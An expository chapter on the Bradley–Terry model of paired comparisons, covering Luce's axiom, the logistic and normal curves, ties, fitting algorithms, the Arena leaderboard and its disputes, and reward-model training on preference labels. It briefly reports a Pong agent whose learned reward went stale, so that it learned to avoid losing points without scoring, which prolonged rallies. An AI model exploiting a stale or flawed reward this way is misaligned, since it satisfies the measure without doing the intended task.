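The first two factors in the integral give the probability density of i's alarm going off at time t, and the last is the probability that j's alarm has not gone off by then. With three alarms at rates 6, 2 and 1, A's alarm goes off first with probability 6/9, so the noise model also reproduces Luce's rule for larger menus.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley. In 1967 Thompson and Singh gave a psychological reason for the Gumbel distribution, supposing that a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the sensation's strength is the average of the stimuli, its distribution is close to normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If its strength is that of the strongest stimulus, it has an extreme-value distribution,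 often the Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry. The choice between the curves then depends on whether judges average their impressions or respond to the most striking one, but nobody has the count of stimuli needed to determine which they do.

The economist Daniel McFadden made noisy utility a standard tool in the economics of choice. The error represents whatever the analyst cannot observe about the buyer and the product. When the errors are independent Gumbel variables, economists call the model the multinomial logit. Yellott and McFadden each proved, under some extra conditions, that Gumbel errors are the only independent errors that yield Luce's rule for menus of every size.

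The result is much weaker with pairs alone, because only the difference between the two errors affects the choice. Any error distribution gives the logistic form if that difference follows a logistic distribution. Yellott showed that the Gumbel is not the only such distribution, though the others are unappealing, and that three-way choices are enough to identify it. So no number of preference labels on pairs can show that judges' errors are Gumbel.

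### Win totals and maximum entropy

Bühlmann and Huber require win totals to be sufficient for the strengths, which is similar to Cox's case for simple sufficient statistics. Suppose A, B and C each play the other two once. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each item has one win. Reversing all three results leaves the totals unchanged, so if the totals are sufficient, the ratio between the probabilities of the two cycles cannot depend on the strengths. That ratio is 1 when the items are equally strong, so the two cycles must always be equally likely, which is the product rule again.

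It is debatable whether win counts should be sufficient to determine strength. Hamilton and colleagues give an example with five teams that each play the others once. Team A loses only to E, B loses only to A, and C loses only to A and B. D and E win once each. D's win is over E, and E's is over A, one of the two strongest teams. Bradley–Terry gives D and E the same strength of 1, with 2.75 for C and 7.57 for both A and B. Wei and Kendall's alternative method from the 1950s weights each win by the loser's rating and repeats the calculation until the ratings settle. It rates E at 0.95, above both C at 0.87 and D at 0.55. Sports leagues have a strong convention of counting all wins equally, which favours Bradley–Terry. Equal counting is less obviously right for a language model's answer that beats an excellent rival but loses to all the poor ones, even when all answers face the same schedule.

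The maximum-entropy argument also starts from win totals. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a single choice it is highest at 50–50. Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988 considered every set of probabilities under which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Of these, the Bradley–Terry set has the most entropy. This is attractive if we want to assume as little as possible beyond the totals, but matching only the totals is itself an assumption. Luce doubted that the entropy principle applied to choice at all.

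### Logistic against normal

The logistic and normal curves combine probabilities differently. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve multiplies the odds, 3 × 3 = 9, and predicts 0.900 for A over C. The normal curve adds distances. Each 75% corresponds to 0.674 on the standard normal scale, and the total of 1.349 corresponds to 0.911. Latta (1979), in *Composition Rules for Probabilities from Paired Comparisons*, calls the normal model "more extreme" for this reason, and shows that curves with short tails tend to be more extreme than curves with long ones.

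Yellott discusses a third model, which Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. Each option has a threshold and becomes eligible when a randomly varying level of excitation exceeds it. If both options are eligible, each is equally likely to be chosen. The table compares the three models' predictions when A is chosen over B with the same probability as B is chosen over C.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C, logistic | A over C, normal | A over C, Dawkins |
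|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.680 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| 0.95 | 0.9972 | 0.9995 | 0.9950 |

Dawkins reported a large amount of data on paired choices, and according to Yellott all three models fit it very well.

Separating the logistic curve from the normal one would take thousands of comparisons. Even if we knew that the first two shares were exactly 0.75, we would need about 5,300 comparisons of A with C for an 80% chance of telling 0.900 from 0.911 at the 5% significance level. In practice we would have to estimate all three shares, which raises the requirement to about 10,000 independent comparisons of each pair, or 30,000 in all.

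More lopsided pairs need fewer comparisons, roughly 1,400 per pair when the first two shares are 0.90, but judging errors can easily distort the result. Suppose the normal curve is exactly right and judges click the wrong answer 1% of the time. The first two shares then fall from 0.900 to 0.892, and the third falls from 0.995 to 0.985. The logistic curve predicts a third share of 0.986 from the first two, so a 1% error rate is enough to make normal data look logistic. A large dataset can pool evidence from many triples of items, but pooling does not remove errors of this kind.

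In a typical example from Cattelan's survey article, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities, two at a time, as places to spend a term abroad. Cattelan splits the undecided answers evenly and fits the normal curve. Fitting the logistic curve to the same counts changes the predictions very little. The predicted share choosing London over Paris is 66.3% under the normal curve and 66.6% under the logistic. For London over Stockholm, the most lopsided pair, the predictions are 83.7% and 83.2%. That gap of 0.5 points is the largest for any pair, but the observed share of 85.6% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the data provide almost no basis for choosing between the curves.

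The remaining reason to choose the logistic form is convenience. In a survey written with colleagues, Hamilton recalls being asked at a conference why anyone would choose Bradley–Terry over Thurstone's model, and answering vaguely about "analytic niceness and simplicity". The answer was reasonable, since the Bradley–Terry probability takes one addition and one division, while the normal curve requires an integral with no simple formula. Glickman notes that standard logistic regression software fits the model quickly. Bradley compared the choice to the one between logits and probits in bio-assay, and used the logistic form in his 1982 chapter because it had more extensions. For a reward model, the gradient is also trivial to compute, because the derivative of a label's log-likelihood with respect to its score difference is one minus the label's predicted probability.

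The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are also endpoints of one family. Suppose two teams score at random at constant rates and the first to score wins. The win probabilities then follow Bradley–Terry. Hal Stern showed in 1990 that a generalisation of this race, which in effect requires more and more points to win, approaches Thurstone's model. So a bad fit under one curve is rarely a reason to expect a good fit under the other. Both models also assume that each item has a single score, which is usually more doubtful than the choice of curve.

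### Near-duplicate options

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom came from the economist Gérard Debreu in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu's example used recordings of classical music, but economists usually use buses. A commuter chooses between a car and a red bus and takes each half the time. A blue bus is then added that is identical to the red one apart from its colour. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so every pair is a 50–50 choice. Luce's axiom then requires equal probabilities for all three, which cuts the car's share from a half to a third. A more sensible prediction is a half for the car and a quarter for each bus.

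In the noisy-utility version, the problem arises because the model draws independent errors for the red bus and the blue bus, as if the commuter could be in the mood for one and not the other. Luce's rule fails when only one option has copies, but it behaves well if we duplicate every option. Yellott imagines a person offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and then several identical servings of each. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same, and among models with independent errors, only the Gumbel guarantees that it does. With normal errors, if a drink is chosen over one other drink 75% of the time, its share would rise to about 88% with ten servings of each.

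Later models correct this by accounting for similarity between options. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* proposes a rule under which a person first picks an attribute, such as travelling by bus, and then picks among the options that have it. When no two options share an attribute, this reduces to Luce's rule.

Defenders of Bradley–Terry can reply that Debreu's case requires a choice among three options. When the car and the two buses are compared in pairs, the odds are 1 in every pair, so they satisfy the product rule exactly (1 × 1 = 1), and equal scores predict every choice correctly. The problem therefore doesn't arise when judges see only two answers at a time.

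This reply is right about the example but doesn't fully answer the objection, partly because developers may want to use scores from pairs to predict choices from larger sets. Suppose a model produces ten answers, nine of them near-copies and one quite different, and judges are evenly split on every pair. Luce's rule gives the different answer a 10% chance of being picked as the best, but 50% would be more plausible.

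Similarity can also distort choices between pairs. Make the blue bus slightly cheaper than the red one. A commuter who is torn between driving and taking the bus may still take the car half the time against either bus, but would almost always choose the blue bus over the red. Say they do so 95% of the time. The product rule now fails badly, because odds of 1 for blue over car and 1 for car over red imply odds of 1 for blue over red, and the actual odds are 19. If we fit Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it compromises:

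| Pair | Actual share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bus over red bus | 95% | 79% |
| Blue bus over car | 50% | 66% |
| Car over red bus | 50% | 66% |

Every prediction is off by 16 points, and more data would not reduce the error. The same pattern could appear when judges compare two answers that are identical except for a spelling mistake, and also compare each of them with a third answer written in a different style.

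Thurstone's full law can represent this through r, the correlation between the two items' errors. If two items differ by half a standard deviation and their errors are independent, the better one wins 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, most of the noise cancels and it wins 87% of the time. Thurstone expected a judge's generous mood to raise the ratings of both specimens, making r positive, and contrast between the specimens to make it negative. He thought contrast had little effect for complex specimens such as handwriting, and usually set r to zero. The correlation causes problems when it is high for similar items and low for others. Yellott's analysis shows that a correlation shared by all pairs would be harmless, because it only changes the unit of the scale.

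Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests is consistent with this. He found that the model usually fitted well, and when it didn't, one or more items often had a characteristic the others lacked.

### How much the derivations prove

Hamilton and colleagues regard the number and variety of routes to the model as a sign that it is widely applicable. But the routes are much weaker evidence that the model is true than their number suggests, because they repeat the same product rule and give someone who doubts it no new reason to accept it. Good's rule is the model in another notation, and Luce's axiom reduces to Good's rule for pairs. Assuming that win totals are sufficient leads to the same model, and the maximum-entropy argument starts from those same totals. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that several of the axioms "might even be thought of as restatements of the same idea".

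Derivations from a mechanism are different, because they would support the model if we had evidence that judges worked that way. Gumbel errors are one such mechanism, but labels on pairs can't confirm them. Another is the sudden-death contest, in which two players each make an attempt and repeat until one succeeds and the other fails. Each player's probability of winning then has exactly the Bradley–Terry form, with their odds of success on an attempt as their strength. A judge could do the same by marking each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and starting again whenever the marks agreed. This would extend the matched-pairs argument to forced choices between two good answers or two bad ones. But it requires fresh, independent marks at every reading, and a judge who finds both answers acceptable the first time will probably find them acceptable again.

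If judges favour A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will favour A over C by 6 to 1. This may be true for some judges and answers but not others, so only direct comparisons of A with C can test it. Sets that include near-duplicates are a good place to look for failures.

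## Collecting comparisons and fitting scores to a fixed set of items

Whoever plans the data collection decides which pairs of items judges compare directly. Planning is easiest when the items are few and fixed, such as six universities or a list of language models, because judges can then compare the same pair many times.

### Which pairs to compare

Suppose a developer wants to rank ten answers and can pay for 450 labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the answers are about equally good, so every choice is close to 50–50. The developer could ask judges to compare all 45 pairs, to compare one answer with each of the other nine, or to compare only neighbours in a chain of the ten answers.

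| Design | Labels per compared pair | Standard error of a score difference |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 10 | 0.28 for every pair |
| One common opponent | 50 | 0.28 against the common opponent, 0.40 between any other two |
| Chain | 50 | 0.28 between neighbours, 0.85 between the two ends |

With n labels on a pair, the variance of the estimated score difference is about 1/(n p(1−p)), where p is the true choice probability. Variances add along a chain of comparisons, and the variances of separate routes between the same two items combine like resistors in parallel. In the first design, ten direct labels alone would give a standard error of 0.63. Adding the indirect routes through the other eight answers reduces it to 0.28.

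That gain depends entirely on the product rule. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared direct and indirect evidence in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares language models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that didn't end in a tie. Under the product rule, their results against the same other models imply 60.3%. The direct share has a standard error of only about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A developer interested in one particular pair should therefore collect direct comparisons of that pair.

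Close pairs are also more informative than lopsided ones. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0475 when one item wins 95% of the time, so a label on an even pair gives about five times as much information about the score difference. If all items face one common opponent, that opponent should be of middling strength. The title of *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reflects the same advice.

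### How many labels per pair

For a single pair, the standard error of the log-odds is √(1/wins + 1/losses). When fifteen judges out of twenty choose A, the log-odds are 1.10 and the standard error is √(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.52. A 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.11, which corresponds to a probability between 0.52 and 0.89. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. If 60 judges out of 80 chose A, the interval for the probability would be 0.64 to 0.83.

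These figures assume independent labels. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, discusses an experiment in which the same 30 secretaries compared every pair of five typewriter ribbons. When one judge's labels depend on each other, the scores still converge on the right values if the model holds, but the usual standard errors are invalid. Large datasets have similar problems. Bakshi and colleagues found that Arena votes up to August 2024 had 1.71 times the variance expected from independent choices, so the usual standard errors are about 24% too small.

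### Whether to allow ties

A judge who sees no difference between two answers can guess or record a tie. Guesses add noise but keep the data binary. Ties preserve more information, but the analyst then has to decide how to handle them.

Davidson's 1970 model adds a parameter ν for the frequency of ties:

P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j + 2ν√(w_i w_j))

P(tie) = 2ν√(w_i w_j) / (w_i + w_j + 2ν√(w_i w_j))

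Here ν is the odds of a tie between two equally strong items. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model instead supposes that a judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold, which leads to

P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + θw_j)

with θ at least 1. Ties take up whatever probability remains after the two possible wins. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties never happen, but they disagree about what a tie means. Suppose A is three times as strong as B, a score difference of 1.10, and equal items tie 35% of the time:

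| | Davidson | Rao and Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen | 51% | 59% |
| Tie | 32% | 27% |
| B chosen | 17% | 14% |
| Score difference if the analyst drops ties | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| Score difference if each tie counts as half a win for both | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model but exaggerates the differences between scores under Rao and Kupper's. Counting ties as half-wins, as the Elo system does in chess, shrinks the differences under both. The choice matters little when ties are rare. In the Viennese survey of universities, where 9% of students had no preference between London and Paris, Cattelan found that modelling the ties hardly changed the scores and did not change the ranking. Ties are much more common on Arena, where they made up 35% of votes between unrelated models.

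Judges can also say how strongly they prefer an item. The secretaries used a seven-point scale, and Agresti's model estimates odds of 3.4 that they mildly preferred ribbon 3 to ribbon 4 rather than the reverse. The model squares these odds for a moderate preference and cubes them for a strong one, giving 11.5 and 38.9. Recording the strength of preference provides more information per comparison if the steps on the scale are equivalent.

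### Which item to show first

Judges may favour whichever answer they see first. Suppose this adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the first answer wins. If A and B are equally good but A always appears first, A will win 60% of the time and seem 0.4 better than B. More comparisons in the same order can't separate the effect of position from a difference in quality.

Randomising the order removes nearly all of this bias. If A's true score advantage is 1.10, A wins 82% of the time when it appears first and 67% when it appears second. The average is 74%, close to the 75% expected without the bias. The remaining error disappears if the analyst records the order and gives it a coefficient in the regression.

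### Expected wins equal observed wins

Let c_ij be the number of times judges chose i over j, and n_ij = c_ij + c_ji the number of times they compared the two. The log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σ c_ij ln σ(s_i − s_j)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Its derivative with respect to one item's score is

∂ℓ/∂s_i = W_i − Σ_j n_ij σ(s_i − s_j)

where W_i is the item's total number of wins and the sum is the number of wins that the model expects. The gradient is therefore observed wins minus expected wins. Raising the score of an item that has won more often than expected increases the likelihood, and at the maximum the two numbers agree for every item.

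Suppose judges make 22 comparisons among four items. Each row shows how often they chose that item over each of the others.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Wins | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | – | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 3 | – | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 7 | 9 |

If all four scores are equal, A should win five of its ten comparisons. It won three, so its gradient is −2. The gradients for B, C and D are 1.5, −2 and 2.5. Fitting the model gives strengths of 0.640 for A, 1.043 for B, 0.660 for C and 2.270 for D, scaled so that their product is 1. B has the most wins, but D won a larger share of its comparisons and has the highest strength.

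A's expected wins under these strengths are

5 × 0.640/(0.640 + 1.043) + 5 × 0.640/(0.640 + 2.270) = 1.90 + 1.10 = 3.00

which matches its three observed wins. The model can also predict comparisons that never took place. Judges never compared A with C, and the predicted probability that they would choose A is 0.640/(0.640 + 0.660), or 49%.

### Zermelo's algorithm and Newman's

Setting the gradient to zero gives one equation per item, but these equations have no general solution in closed form. Zermelo's answer was to rearrange them as

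new w_i = W_i / Σ_j ( n_ij / (w_i + w_j) )

and apply this to each item in turn until the strengths stop changing. If every strength starts at 1, the first update for A is 3/(5/2 + 5/2) = 0.6.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equations differently:

new w_i = Σ_j ( c_ij w_j / (w_i + w_j) ) / Σ_j ( c_ji / (w_i + w_j) )

The fraction w_j/(w_i + w_j) is the probability that i would lose to j. Its sum over i's wins measures how surprising those wins were, and the sum of i's probability of winning over its losses measures how surprising the losses were. These two totals are equal at the maximum. Factoring w_i out of the second total and solving for that factor gives Newman's formula. The first update for A is 1.5/3.5 = 0.43.

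After one round on the four items, with scores rescaled so that their product is 1, Zermelo's method gives D a score of 1.45 and Newman's gives it 2.04. After two rounds, the scores are 1.70 and 2.29, compared with a final value of 2.27. Both methods reach the same answer whenever a maximum exists, because the log-likelihood is concave and has only one peak.

The difference grows with the size of the problem. In simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's algorithm took an average of 1,270 rounds to converge and Newman's took 12. The advantage was smaller in real data. For plays in American football, for example, Zermelo's algorithm took 49 rounds and Newman's took 15. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to contests with more than two participants and reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times.

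The choice of fitting method matters little for a handful of items. Newman notes that Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood as well as its slope, is usually fastest for such small sets. Its computation per step grows with the cube of the number of items, so it becomes impractical for large sets.

### How uncertain the scores are

The prediction for A against C is very uncertain. The data compare A and C only indirectly, through B and through D, and these two estimates of the score difference have variances of 1.38 and 2.60. Combining them gives a standard error of 0.95 for the difference and a 95% interval of 13% to 86% for the probability that judges would choose A. D's first place is also uncertain, because none of its leads over the other three items is as large as 1.5 standard errors.

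Comparing two items requires the standard error of the difference between their scores, which we can't calculate from their separate standard errors alone. In Cattelan's fit, Stockholm's score is fixed at zero, and St. Gallen and Milan have standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. If these two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.062. But both are measured against Stockholm, so they share part of their error, and the correct figure is about 0.043. St. Gallen's lead of 0.085 over Milan is therefore 1.98 standard errors instead of 1.4. Analysts can publish the full covariance table or, more compactly, quasi-standard errors, which are adjusted so that readers can combine them as if the estimates were independent. For St. Gallen and Milan these are 0.030 and 0.031.

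### When no finite scores fit best

Maximum likelihood gives no unique answer if the items fall into groups that judges never compare with each other, like the poems and programs mentioned earlier. Cattelan notes that researchers can combine two studies of drinks only if at least one drink appears in both.

The method also fails if an item never loses. Raising its score always makes its wins more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. The same happens when no item in one group ever loses to an item in another, even if every item has both wins and losses within its own group. Software may not report an error. It often returns a large score with a very large standard error, and the exact score depends only on when the fitting stopped.

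Lester Ford's 1957 condition, which Hamilton and colleagues adopt in their survey, rules out both problems. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. The four-item table meets this condition because A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. It does so only narrowly, because if D had won the two comparisons it lost, it would be undefeated and its strength would be infinite.

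The usual remedy is a prior or a penalty that favours moderate scores. Newman uses a prior under which an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This amounts to giving each item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against the same opponent of strength 1. These results connect all the items through that opponent, so Ford's condition always holds.

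The prior reduces D's strength from 2.27 to about 1.97 for the 22 comparisons. If D had won all nine of its comparisons, the prior would give it a strength of about 6. This is much more useful than infinity, but the data alone can't justify it. Any larger value would fit the data even better, and a weaker prior would have produced a larger value. The prior also makes unconnected groups look comparable by pulling each of them towards the same average. If one group is much better than the other, the scores won't show it.

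### Adding terms for position, length and style

Since the model is a logistic regression, we can add other variables to the log-odds:

log-odds that the first item wins = s_i − s_j + α + βx_ij

The intercept α measures the advantage of appearing first, and x_ij could be the difference in length between the two answers. The scores then describe how the items would compare if position gave neither an advantage and the answers were equally long.

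LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that started Chatbot Arena, introduced this approach on its leaderboard as "style control". Its variables are answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, and A's answers are typically one unit longer. If each extra unit of length adds 0.25 to the score difference, the adjusted difference is 0.16 and A's predicted share of wins falls to 54%.

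The adjusted score measures something different from the unadjusted score and isn't necessarily better. Longer answers might win votes because their length impresses readers or because they contain more of what readers asked for. The regression can't separate these effects, so it counts both as style. Style effects also vary with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* noted in August 2025 that style worked differently in search than in ordinary chat, and the site went back to an unadjusted model for search.

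### From Elo ratings to the Arena leaderboard

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own prompt. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which describes the site's earlier period, visitors could vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into scores.

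The scores use the scale of Elo's chess ratings, on which

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one unit of s equal to about 174 rating points. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

Chess organisations update Elo ratings after each game by adding K × (result − expected result), where K is a fixed step size. Each update is a small gradient step that uses only the latest game, so the order of the games matters. Suppose K is 32 and two players both start at 1000. A player who wins the first game and loses the second ends up at 998.5, while one who loses first and then wins ends up at 1001.5. Recent games should perhaps count for more in chess, because players improve and decline. For a language model that doesn't change, sensitivity to order is just noise, and *Mediocrity is the key* gives this as the reason Chatbot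 Arena switched to fitting all the votes together.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A seven-point lead implies that voters would choose Carbon over Argon 51% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 19,000 untied votes between the two.

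The site has changed its methods several times since mid-2025:

- **July 2025:** Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and its filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity. It also replaced bootstrap intervals, which require refitting the model to many resampled datasets, with a formula, and gave less weight to frequently compared models.
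- **September 2025:** It started to remove votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.
- **May 2026:** It began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a variable for each bias.

If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, reweighting the votes would not change the scores being estimated and would only make the estimates less precise. Arena acknowledges that reweighting widens the intervals. It makes sense if the model is only approximately right, because the weights then determine which pairs the model fits best.

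IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the rankings, lists Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes in early September and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. To avoid overstating leads this small, Arena gives each model a range of possible ranks. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and the worst assumes that every model with an overlapping interval is ahead of it. This rule is cautious because intervals of ± 5 and ± 4 overlap until the gap reaches nine points, whereas a direct test on two independent estimates would find a difference at about 6.4.

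### Disputes over the rankings

When the leading models have close scores, a few votes can decide which ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or 30 in a million, can change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Those votes were chosen because they were the most influential, so the same number of random errors would rarely have this effect. Manipulation is the greater concern, because the result indicates how little a manipulator would need to do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites separate research suggesting that adversarial voting can inflate a model's rank, and argues that telling developers when testing starts, and under which alias, may make this easier. Arena's filter for anomalous voters partly addresses the problem.

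The main charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model before release and publish only the best score. One of them tested 27. Picking the highest of several noisy scores biases the published score upwards. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that its rules allow every developer to test multiple versions and that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive.

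The two sides also disagreed about the size of the bias. An unsigned rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the critics simulated a gain of 100 points from testing 20 versions, and puts the true effect at roughly a tenth of that or less. A rough calculation supports the rebuttal if the versions are equally good. LMArena used to publish scores after 2,000 votes, when the standard error is about 8 points, and the best of 20 such scores is on average about 15 points too high. But real versions differ, so a company that tests 27 of them can find the one voters like best, and more votes don't remove that advantage. Applying the same rules to everyone also doesn't give a small laboratory the means to build 27 versions. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its public release.

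Arena also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena publishes some of its votes and its ranking code, which is described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. Outsiders can therefore check the calculation, but not every decision about which models to sample and which votes to exclude.

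Bakshi and colleagues criticize the Bradley–Terry model itself. They multiply each score difference by a factor that depends on how closely the two models are related. With ties dropped, the factor relative to unrelated pairs was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% win probability to 76%. This is the near-duplicate problem from the bus example, and the effect was stronger when the two models' answers were more similar in wording.

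The size of the effect depends partly on ties, which are more common between related models. For two versions of the same model, the factor falls to 1.21 under Davidson's model and 1.19 when ties count as half-wins. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, with much less precise factors of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, since most of a model's opponents are unrelated to it. The correction matters more to a company checking whether its new model beats the old one. The leaderboard scores implied a 55% chance that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 untied votes.

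## Training a reward model on preference labels

Arena can score hundreds of language models because judges compare the same models many times. But when a developer collects preference labels for training, nearly every answer is new, and a judge compares it only once, with one other answer. The developer also wants scores for answers that no model has produced yet.

A neural network calculates the reward r(x,y) from features of the text of prompt x and answer y, much as Firth tried to predict journals' scores from their features. Fitting a separate score for each answer fails if each answer appears in only one comparison, because maximum likelihood then pushes the score difference in every pair to infinity. That method also can't score new answers.

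Developers usually build this network from a language model. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, they add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number:

r(x,y) = v · h(x,y)

Here h is the internal state, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and v is a list of weights of the same length. If training changed only v, this would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' values of h. Training normally changes h as well, so the likelihood no longer has a single peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and notes that larger reward models generally do better on new data.

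### The loss and its gradient

Let Δ be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss for one label is the negative logarithm of its Bradley–Terry probability:

loss = −ln σ(Δ) = ln(1 + exp(−Δ))

Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, which is the same as maximising the likelihood. Writing θ for the network's parameters, the gradient is

∇_θ loss = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × (∇_θ r(x, chosen) − ∇_θ r(x, rejected))

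The first factor, 1 − σ(Δ), sets how strongly the pair affects the update. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's.

Suppose the reward model gives two answers rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, and the judge chooses the first. Then Δ is 0.8, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.690, the loss is 0.371 and the gradient weight is 0.310. If the judge chooses the second answer instead, Δ is −0.8 and the weight rises to 0.690.

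| Δ | Probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to the gradient, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes as an implicit focus on hard examples. Some hard examples are mislabelled, and a mislabelled pair at Δ = −4 has about 55 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair at Δ = 4.

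A large network may also rank every training pair correctly. The loss then keeps falling as the rewards grow, just as it does for an item that never loses. Lambert reports that the most common precaution is to go through the data only once.

### Rewards from video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Others had trained agents from comparisons before, but on much simpler tasks. Here, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to respond. The network gave a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum:

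P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(total reward of clip 1 − total reward of clip 2)

Nobody told the network which moment made a clip better. It could work this out only because similar moments turned up in many clips.

Contractors could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues discarded the incomparable pairs and treated a tie as half a choice for each clip, which makes the loss smallest when the two clips have equal total predicted reward.

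They also assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05. They did this because people make some errors however obvious the right choice is, whereas the plain formula lets the error rate fall towards zero. The change reduces the influence of mislabelled pairs. At Δ = −4, for example, the gradient weight drops from 0.98 to 0.24. The standard loss in Lambert's chapter doesn't allow for random responses.

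Agents trained on 700 human labels per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated labels to equally efficient, and on one task they were better. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little. In another experiment, which had no true reward to compare with, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels collected in less than an hour.

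Christiano and colleagues also compared pairwise labels with numerical scores by training the network on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than whether they were positive or negative, neither method was consistently better.

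"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that when all the labels were collected at the start of training, the learned reward became unreliable as the agent's behaviour changed. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long rallies. A reward model for language has the same weakness if the policy writes answers unlike those that judges compared.

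### Rankings split into pairs

OpenAI used the method on a wide range of customers' prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, because ranking several at once was faster than comparing pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 labels and nine yield 36. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and learned from about 33,000 prompts.

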